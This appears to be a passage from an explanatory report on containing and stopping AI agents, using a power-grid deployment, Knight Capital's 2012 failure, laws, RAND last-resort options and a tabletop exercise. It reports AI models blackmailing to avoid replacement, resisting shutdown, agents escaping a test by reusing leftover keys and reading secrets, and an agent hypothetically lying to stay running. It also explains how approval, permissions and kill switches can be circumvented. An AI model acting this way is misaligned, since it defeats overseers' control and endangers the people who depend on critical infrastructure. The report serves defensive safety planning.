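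These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and they answered multiple-choice questions instead of working with tools. Tice and colleagues also left out the reinforcement learning that companies now use heavily, which may have contributed to both the resistance in Palisade's maths test and the July breakout. Stories about hostile machines may help explain why a model blackmails an executive who plans to replace it, but they are less likely to explain why 700 agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better score.

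The Next Web (2026) argues that the role of fiction makes the blackmail less mysterious, because the model was only continuing a familiar pattern. If so, a model could still do the same thing with real tools, but developers would have a remedy. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding examples of AI behaving well to the training data worked much better than removing discussion of AI. It worked almost as well when they added the examples only in the last 1% of the initial training, so developers could try it on a model they had already built.

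## Limiting what a system can reach: a power grid example

Better training may make a model less likely to resist shutdown, but an electricity company that wants to use an agent on its grid can't yet confirm that the training worked. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research suggest limiting where people use a model, what it can reach and what it has authority to do, instead of waiting to learn what it can do or tends to do.

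### The proposal

Researchers don't agree on which abilities an AI system would need to cause loss of control, which smaller skills make up those abilities, or how much of each would be dangerous. AI companies base their thresholds on different things. Anthropic's first threshold for AI research is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much a model has already sped up AI development. Neither marks the point at which people would lose control. Some abilities that are harmless separately might also be dangerous together.

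By contrast, a company can make a list of what it has connected an agent to. Stix and colleagues recommend these steps:

| | What to do |
|---|---|
| Deployment context (job and setting) | Decide whether the use is high-stakes. Work out how a failure could spread to connected systems. |
| Affordances (what it can reach) | Leave out any that the job doesn't need. List everything the others make possible, including harm, and restrict them through permissions. |
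| Permissions (what it may do) | Grant the minimum. Weigh the benefit of each permission against the loss of human oversight. |

For both affordances and permissions, they add that a more advanced system might talk poorly informed users into giving it more.

A use is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and could spread before people have time to respond. The setting alone doesn't determine the stakes. An AI system that only transcribes an army's old documents is much less risky than one that helps select targets. Stix and colleagues would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

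An AI assistant that manages someone's email doesn't need internet access, because the user can supply any information it lacks. It doesn't need to delete messages either, since archiving them also clears the inbox and the user can undo it. It can see when the user is busy without seeing what the appointments are. These limits barely inconvenience the user. Limits like these are harder to set for a power grid, where the most useful permissions are often the most dangerous.

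### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across eight US states and into Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), which investigated for the two governments, reported that about 50 million people were in the affected area and concluded that the failure was preventable.

First, a power station in Ohio shut down unexpectedly. Three high-capacity lines then short-circuited against trees that their owner, FirstEnergy, had failed to trim. EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* says FirstEnergy's staff didn't know that their line-monitoring software had stopped working. When another major line failed, its power shifted onto lines in neighbouring areas that couldn't carry it, and the blackout spread from there.

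A bug disabled the program that should have given operators visible and audible warnings. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the bug was in an energy management system with four million lines of code. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, but it didn't understand how bad the situation had become.

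NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, objected to blaming the blackout on software or trees. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traces the causes to what people and organisations decided or failed to do. That is reasonable, since people chose how to trim the trees, train the staff and maintain the software. But for anyone planning to use AI on a grid, it matters that the alarm program controlled no switches and contributed to the blackout by leaving operators uninformed.

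Research cited in *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* found about 90 more deaths than usual in New York City during the blackout, an increase of 28%. Official counts can miss most such deaths. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, Spain confirmed seven deaths, but *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* estimates about 160 more. Delayed emergency care and interrupted treatment for chronic illness may explain some of them.

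In both cases, most people had their power back within a day or two. Stix and colleagues estimate the cost of a much longer failure, based on a published scenario in which AI causes severe blackouts. They assume that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months, and that each lost megawatt-hour costs the economy $10,000 to $15,000. The total is between $0.82 trillion and $3.69 trillion, with a midpoint of about $2.26 trillion. The range is wide because the assumptions are rough, but even the low end is hundreds of times the threshold they use for a national-level event.

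### What a grid agent could reach

Suppose an electricity company supplies two million people, whose demand peaks at 3,000 megawatts. All the numbers in this example are invented. The company wants an agent, built on a language model, to help its control room plan the next day and respond to faults. Its engineers list everything they might connect the agent to. For each item, they ask whether the agent needs it for the job and what else it would let the agent do.

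| Proposed access | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read line loads, voltages and temperatures | Keep, using a copy of the data |
| Read weather and demand forecasts | Keep, but deliver them to the agent so that it doesn't need the internet |
| Read the control room's email | Remove |
| Recommend which power stations to run tomorrow | Keep |
| Recommend which lines to switch off for repair | Keep, with a separate check by an engineer |
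| Charge and discharge large batteries | Consider, within limits |
| Open and close breakers on transmission lines | Remove |
| Cut off neighbourhoods in an emergency | Remove |
| Change the settings of protective equipment | Remove |
| Manage its own servers, backups and passwords | Remove |

Some of these are easy to overlook because they don't involve electricity. An agent with access to email might learn about maintenance plans without staff having to tell it, but it could also learn about plans to replace it, as the models in Anthropic's blackmail test did. An agent that manages its own servers could do much more to resist a shutdown than one that doesn't.

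The engineers also have to consider what depends on the grid. Many power stations burn gas, and some gas pipelines use electric pumps, so a blackout can cut off the fuel needed to restore power. A failure can also spread to neighbouring companies, as it did in 2003, so the company has to count more than its own customers when estimating the harm a failure could do.

### Advice, approval or direct control

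The company could use the agent in three ways. Suppose it makes 40 suggestions an hour, and an operator needs three minutes to check each one properly.

| | Advice only | Approval of each action | Direct control within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | An operator enters the command by hand | Software carries out the action once an operator approves it | The agent acts alone |
| Time to act | About five minutes | About three minutes | Seconds |
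| Staff | The existing control room, which can ignore minor suggestions | Two extra operators on every shift | Fewer operators, but more engineers to set and test the limits |
| How the agent could do harm | By misleading operators | By getting an operator to approve a harmful action | By misusing anything within its limits |

Checking the agent's 40 suggestions an hour would take 120 minutes of work, enough to keep two operators fully occupied. Filling one post day and night takes about five employees, so the company would have to hire about ten. It could instead require approval only for important actions. If 4 of the 40 were important, checking them would take 12 minutes an hour, which the existing staff could manage. But the company would then have to decide whether to drop the other 36 or let the agent carry them out without approval.

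Direct control is safest when the grid can absorb the worst thing the agent could do. Suppose a separate controller lets the agent charge or discharge the batteries at up to 50 megawatts and limits how quickly the agent can change the rate. The largest possible swing, from full charging to full discharging, is 100 megawatts, about 3% of peak demand. Grid operators already keep power in reserve in case a large power station fails without warning. If this company's reserve is 600 megawatts, it can cover the largest swing the agent could cause.

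That calculation fails if the company installs ten such agents. They might all make the same mistake at once, especially if they run on the same model, and the reserve can't cover a swing of 1,000 megawatts. The limit therefore has to apply to all the agents together.

An agent that only gives advice can still cause a disaster. If operators rely on it to sort their alarms, it has the same role as the software that failed in 2003. It could also give false advice to keep itself running, such as a warning that the grid will become unstable if anyone switches the agent off tonight. To check such a claim, operators need alarms and measurements that don't pass through the agent.

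### What official guidance asks

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The document describes predictive machine learning as typical of systems close to the equipment, where it can spot early signs of a fault. Large language models are typically used in the business offices, on data exported from the control network. According to the document, they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

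CISA and its partners advise companies to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also tell companies to first check whether an established tool would do the job. This weakens the case for letting a language model run the batteries, because a language model is often least useful for jobs that leave no time for human approval. Ordinary controllers can already respond to changes on the grid faster than a language model could, and engineers can predict their behavior.

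Stricter guidance, specifically on agents, followed in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. One of its examples is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which turns off security updates to avoid restarting. The company in the earlier grid example made the same kind of mistake when it told its agent to "maintain continuous operation at all times".

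The guidance also says that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. An agent shouldn't be able to extend its own privileges or alter the logs of its actions. When it isn't sure what to do, it should stop and refer the matter to a person.

Taken literally, this rule would allow the grid agent to summarise maintenance records but probably not to recommend which lines to switch off. That may be too cautious for a recommendation that an engineer checks separately, but the rule is sensible for direct control. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated it in August after an incident involving an AI agent.

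Neither document reflects settled practice. The guidance on agents opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and the December guidance is voluntary. The grid's reliability rules were also voluntary in 2003, and the Task Force's most urgent recommendation was to make them mandatory, with substantial penalties for companies that broke them.

Mandatory rules can still miss changes in AI. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that when a supplier updates its model, a utility's AI tool may behave differently even though none of the settings that American grid-security rules require the utility to track have changed. The engineers could then be running an agent whose current behavior they never approved.

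### Protections that don't rely on the model

The company can't be sure that the agent will respect its limits, so it needs some protections that work however the agent behaves. Grids have long had such equipment. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line, and if it detects a fault, it opens a breaker within a fraction of a second, without needing a command from the control room. Power stations have similar devices, such as separate hardware that stops a turbine when it spins too fast.

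If the agent tried to push far too much power down a line, a relay should disconnect the line before the equipment burned out. This can keep a blackout to days instead of months, because a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. But relays can also help a blackout spread, because each line they disconnect shifts power onto other lines. Modern relays are small computers, and engineers can often change their settings over a network. A relay protects against the agent only if the agent can't reach those settings.

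Hardware can also control the flow of information. A one-way data link has a transmitter on the grid's side and a receiver on the agent's side, with no equipment for sending anything back. CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfers where data must leave the control network, and they prefer systems that push data out to an AI over those that let the AI enter the network to retrieve it.

A one-way link suits an agent that only gives advice, because an operator can read its suggestion on one screen and enter the command on another. If the operator instead clicks a button to approve an action and software carries it out, the software needs a connection back into the control network. An attacker or the agent itself might use that connection for something other than approved actions. Approving actions this way saves only a couple of minutes compared with advice, and the company has to give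 up the one-way link, its strongest barrier.

Where the agent does need a connection, the company can limit what the agent can do through it. Under the principle of least privilege, each user or program gets only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security patches and has permission to write to any file. Someone outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. If it had been allowed to change only the files the patch affects, it couldn't have deleted them, however badly it misunderstood the request.

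The guidance also recommends passwords and digital keys that expire when a job ends, and a fresh check before every sensitive action instead of one check when the agent starts up. During the July 2026 breakout, some of OpenAI's agents regained control of a service with keys that earlier agents had left behind. Those keys would probably have been useless to them if they had expired with each job.

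Finally, the staff need to be able to run the grid themselves. CISA and its partners want AI-enabled processes to fall back to ordinary automation or manual operation, and they tell companies to decide in advance how poorly an AI system must perform before they switch. They also warn that operators who rely too much on AI may lose the skills they need. New York audited its utilities' use of AI and found a risk in "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

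The company could run the control room without the agent for one shift a week. It would lose some efficiency on those shifts, but the staff would stay in practice. They would also be less likely to hesitate before shutting the agent down, or to believe it if it said the grid couldn't run without it.

### How the limits could give way

The company might start with safe limits and slowly relax them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that handles purchasing. To save time, its owners give it broad access to finances, email and contracts, and review that access only at installation. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent can then use the agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the records look normal because a trusted agent made the changes.

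On the grid, the process might begin with the agent giving good advice for a year. The company might then stop checking its repair recommendations, and later let it switch a few lines itself on quiet nights. Each step would seem reasonable given the agent's record. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the whole assessment at fixed intervals and whenever the risk changes, for instance when a more capable model replaces the old one. For that to work, the supplier has to tell the company about model updates in advance. The December guidance suggests writing such requirements into contracts, along with the power to turn AI features off.

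Human approval can also weaken without anyone changing the rules. At 40 suggestions an hour, the agent makes 960 a day. If one in 10,000 is dangerous and an attentive operator catches 90% of those, a dangerous action gets through about once every 104 days. After months of sensible suggestions, the operator may start approving them by habit. If the operator then catches only 30% of the dangerous ones, one gets through about every 15 days.

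The best remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. The guidance on agents recommends sorting actions by their likely impact and by how easily people can reverse them, so that operators can concentrate on the few that matter. The company could also insert false suggestions that do nothing if approved, to see how many the operators reject.

Both remedies cost money, and a company that gives its agents more freedom may be able to run with fewer staff. Stix and colleagues accept that the limits they propose make AI less useful, and they expect economic and strategic pressure to erode those limits over time. Many grid companies have no local competitors, which should reduce the pressure. But they still must control costs, and governments want them to use AI. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations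 and support operators in real time. Such tools don't need direct control of the grid, but if their advice works well, companies could be more tempted to give them that control.

The hardest case for the approach is an agent that takes access nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that future systems might persuade people to relax the limits or get around them in ways nobody can foresee. They present their framework as usable now, not as a lasting solution.

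In the longer term, Stix and colleagues recommend first trying to avoid a state of vulnerability like the one in the weeks before Skynet's attack. If that fails, they say people should assume that a disaster is possible at any time and use several layers of protection to prevent it. These include testing before deployment, controls on what the system can affect, monitoring by people and other AI systems, and emergency plans that are easy to carry out. They don't think giving AI systems the right goals would be enough, because such systems could still malfunction.

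They also argue that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control, and that "every deployment is a roll of the dice". But counting paths doesn't show how likely each one is, and "eventually" can cover very different risks. A 1% chance of disaster each year adds up to about 63% over a century, while a 0.1% chance adds up to about 10%. Limits that reduce the yearly risk are therefore worth having, even if they can't remove it.

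Some of these limits should also work better than others against a capable agent. Permissions and passwords depend on software, and the package service through which OpenAI's agents escaped was also software. A good enough hacker may find a flaw in any of them. But even the best hacker can't send a command back through a link that has no transmitter on the agent's side. The agent would have to persuade someone to connect a cable, and an engineer who knows why the cable is missing is more likely to refuse.

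## Stopping a system that is already running

If an agent gets past the limits on what it can reach, the harm depends on how quickly people can stop it. In one well-documented case, people were slow to stop trading software that had no AI in it. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, lost control of the program that sent its orders to the market. The program kept trading for about 45 minutes while staff looked for the cause, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

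### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading, investigated the failure. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an update that a technician copied to only seven of eight servers. Nobody checked the work. The update reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting switched Power Peg on again.

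Power Peg split customers' orders into smaller ones. It originally counted the shares traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg kept trading after orders were complete, and 212 customer orders became four million trades.

Knight had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff didn't generally read such messages, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

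Staff tried to repair the program while it was still trading by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse because the old function was still on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for halting the program, although some of its other trading was set to shut down automatically when losses passed a limit.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its systems used leftover test data in live trading. The company fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in similar ways. OpenAI did much the same in July 2026, when it closed the route its agents had used through the package service and resumed testing two days later.

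### Detect, decide, stop

A simple sum shows where the time went:

harm = harm per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Senior staff saw almost immediately that something was wrong, so Knight spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do. If someone had disconnected the program after five minutes, the loss at that average rate would have been about $51 million.

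Knight's staff didn't need to know the cause of the fault before disconnecting the system from the market. Suppose disconnecting it would have cost $1 million in lost business. To avoid a $460 million loss, that would have been worth paying if the chance of a serious fault was above 1 in 460. The SEC concluded that technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

In the July 2026 breakout, OpenAI's staff had detected and investigated the agents' activity two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so better detection alone wouldn't have prevented it. The effect of a slow decision is easiest to measure on 19 July, when responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes after an alert to begin stopping the tests. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents read the company's stored secrets about 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. Had the company's new 30-minute rule applied,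 it would have paused the test more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. Finding and shutting down the last related model took another ten days.

The sum is right only if harm builds up at a steady rate, and often it doesn't. OpenAI's agents could do more damage with each set of credentials they found. Other harms happen all at once, such as a nuclear launch. Nobody can recall the missile, so stopping the system even a minute later doesn't help the target. For a system with that kind of power, people have to rely on limits set before deployment, because no stop would be fast enough.

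### What makes a stop work

A stop has to work even when the system has broken into the equipment around it. OpenAI now argues that every security goal needs several independent controls, and that companies should assume models may attack those controls. OpenAI's agents had already obtained credentials for a security monitoring tool. If each of two stops fails one time in ten for unrelated reasons, both will fail one time in a hundred. But if the same password operates both, an agent that steals it can disable both.

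If an AI agent controlled a power grid, a breaker in another building would give operators an independent way to stop it, but they would need separate measurements to know when to use the breaker.

The company then has to test the breaker. Suppose the breaker develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, and staff discover faults only by testing. With a yearly test, a fault goes unnoticed for an average of about six months, so the breaker is out of order about 5% of the time. With a monthly test, the figure is about 0.4%. Testing also gives the staff practice, so they need less time to decide and act.

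Stopping the agent must not damage what it controls. Suppose the electricity company has ten agents, each discharging batteries at 50 megawatts, and someone cuts the power to all ten agents. If the batteries stop too, the grid suddenly loses 500 megawatts, which would use up most of the company's 600-megawatt reserve. If the batteries keep following their last instruction, they'll run flat a few hours later. A better shutdown method would hand the batteries to an ordinary controller that reduces their output slowly while other power stations take over.

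Staff should disconnect the agent from the batteries before they shut down its computers, because a copy running elsewhere could still send commands through an open connection.

Someone on every shift needs the authority to stop the agent without asking permission, and shouldn't be punished for a false alarm. OpenAI says it will make clear who can decide to pause or end an activity. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend written procedures for escalating a problem and regular exercises to test them.

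The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale for such decisions. Level 0 is normal operation. Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests, while Level 4 includes widespread incidents in real use and measurable harm. At Level 5, attempts to correct the system no longer work. The July breakout does not fit this scale well, because the agents were in a controlled test but did measurable harm to another company. Responders let the test run after the early warnings in June, and they might have done the same with this scale, by putting those warnings at Level 1. A scale based on what the agents could reach would have given them more reason to stop it.

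A stop can also be automatic. Under Perimeter, losing contact with the Soviet leadership removed one of the barriers to a launch. An AI system should work the other way round and lose access to the equipment when it loses contact with the people supervising it. This would protect against an agent that cut its operators' communications. But a broken cable could then stop the agent at any time, which is another reason the equipment must be able to run safely without it.

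### Services that can't do without the system

The more a service relies on an AI system, the more harm it does to switch the system off. In the Knight example, disconnecting cost $1 million and made sense if the chance of a serious fault was at least 1 in 460. If it had cost $230 million, staff would have needed to think a fault was at least as likely as not. Similarly, staff who can no longer run a power grid by hand may wait for proof that the agent is dangerous while the harm continues. Regular shifts without the agent would make that delay less likely.

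A company can end every instance of a model on its own computers if it can find them all, but it can't recall a model that other people have downloaded. An AI that could copy itself onto other machines would be even harder to stop. Suppose the number of copies doubles each day and responders then delete a fixed share of them. Deleting 90% would reduce a thousand copies to about two in four days, but deleting 40% would let them grow to about 6,000 in ten days. Responders would have to delete more than half each day to reduce the number at all, and a single missed copy could start the growth again.

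Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They also point out that people can modify and run openly available models with little oversight, so there may be nobody watching for the first signs of danger.

### What the law requires

Laws and bills differ on whether a system needs a stop at all:

| Measure | What it says about stopping or controlling AI | Position in December 2026 |
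|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it | Law, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models must be able to shut down all copies they control | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Operators need a risk management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure | Law since 2025 |
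| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Counts subverting a shutdown mechanism as loss of control | Pending in Congress |

Article 14, the most specific, calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Another article requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Neither requires that the button be independent of the system or that anyone rehearse using it. A software button like the one on Palisade's robot dog might therefore satisfy the wording.

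The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't apply to Skynet. It treats AI in the electricity supply as high-risk when the AI is a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as protecting the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. An agent that balances the grid might not fit that description.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported in June that the EU's Council had approved changes to the Act. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) explains that the changes delayed the duties for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months but left the human oversight requirements unchanged. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU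 has only postponed the problem, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Even if it does, a working way to stop the system is one of the easier demands to justify when people's lives depend on that system.

SB 1047 would have put the duty on developers instead, requiring them to be able to carry out a full shutdown before they began training a very expensive model, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. That objection has some force, since a small model in charge of a grid could do more harm than a large one that summarises documents. But a grid company can stop only its own agent, so if a fault affects every copy of a model, the developer may be the only one able to stop all the copies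 running on its servers.

Montana's bill originally required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return it to people within a reasonable time. That duty was closer to what a grid needs than the enacted law, which kept only the requirement for a risk management policy. A careful company would include a way to stop the AI in its policy, but the law doesn't require one.

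Congress has not passed a general requirement that AI systems be stoppable. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which members of both parties backed in September 2025, would involve the Department of Energy in evaluating AI for loss of control. Its definition of loss of control covers an agent that operates outside its intended scope, as OpenAI's agents did. Evaluation could reveal that a model resists shutdown, but the operator would still need a working way to stop it.

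### Three last resorts

Vermeer's 2025 RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do quickly and alone about a hostile AI that had already spread around the world. The paper assumes the AI poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, so it considers measures that would themselves do enormous damage. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which would usually be better if people knew where the AI was running.

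A nuclear weapon exploded in space can produce an **electromagnetic pulse** of up to 50,000 volts per metre on the ground. That would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field about tenfold, and data centres may be among the better protected buildings. Nobody can predict how much computing equipment would survive.

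Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The military would have to space them out so that the atmosphere could recover between pulses.

The pulses might do more damage to the power grid than to the computers. That could hurt people more than the AI, especially if the AI had backups or shielded robots. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked like the start of an American first strike and might retaliate, so an attempt to stop a rogue AI could start a nuclear war, as Skynet does in the films.

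**A global internet shutdown.** This could stop an AI from spreading and prevent its copies from coordinating. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

| Method | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| Make the largest networks withdraw the routes that direct traffic | Most of these networks are probably outside the United States, and an AI might set up other routes |
| Shut down the root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Other computers keep copies of the records for a while, and an AI could use the numbers directly |
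| Disconnect the exchanges and undersea cables that carry most traffic | There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, as well as private links and satellites |

The internet's address system looks like the easiest target, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. After about a day without those servers, most attempts to look up a website would fail. But this might inconvenience people more than the AI, because people need website names much more than software does.

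Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic without cutting every connection. It would also harm hospitals, banks and power companies. Even if it worked, it would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

**Specialised AI.** One proposal is "digital vermin", programs that would spread through the same computers as the rogue AI and use up the processing power it needs. Another is a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete the rogue AI. These would do less damage than the other options, and Vermeer considers them more likely to work, but nobody is confident about how to build either.

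A hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as the rogue AI it was chasing, making it hard for people to control. Its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, an advantage over the rogue AI, which might have to steal its computing power. The digital vermin would ideally have a built-in kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. A shutdown mechanism for an AI system therefore has to be secured against enemies as well as the system itself.

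### Officials in a rehearsal

The RAND exercise mentioned earlier required people to choose. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs with 50 places in total, about a third filled by current and former US government officials and the rest by analysts. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers. They began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They learned that AI agents were responsible only in the second half, set a week later.

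Until then, much of the discussion was about who had attacked. If it was China, participants thought it would be an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt a move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't do both, so officials might detect an attack at once and still lose a week deciding how to respond.

Some actions made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But participants didn't know which systems were most at risk, how to switch off only those, or what else would fail if they did. They thought the government had little ability to carry out such a shutdown. Private companies own many of the systems, and some manufacturers are abroad.

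Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, in case an attacker took over the software. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights, since whoever controlled the switches could turn off other people's property. In one run, participants warned that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need another way to tell people to use the switches.

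The exercise is more useful for identifying what officials would lack during such an attack. Participants wanted manual controls and backup systems for essential services, secure communications, experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, and a response plan written before the emergency. The exercise is not evidence of how likely such an attack is, because the designers wrote it into the scenario.

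Somani and colleagues also want governments and developers to agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it. They suggest that governments consider making developers report serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. If OpenAI had told outsiders about the agents' activity in June, the July breakout could have been shorter, but only if someone had recognised the activity's importance.

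Vermeer reaches a similar conclusion by examining the last resorts. Those that a country can use alone and without warning are the most likely to cause huge damage and still fail. If governments and companies had agreed on their roles beforehand, they could instead use many smaller shutdowns, each aimed at systems known to be affected. Participants in every run of the exercise wanted a back channel to China for this reason. The channel for AI safety talks that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 could serve as one if the two governments also decide who would answer it in an emergency.
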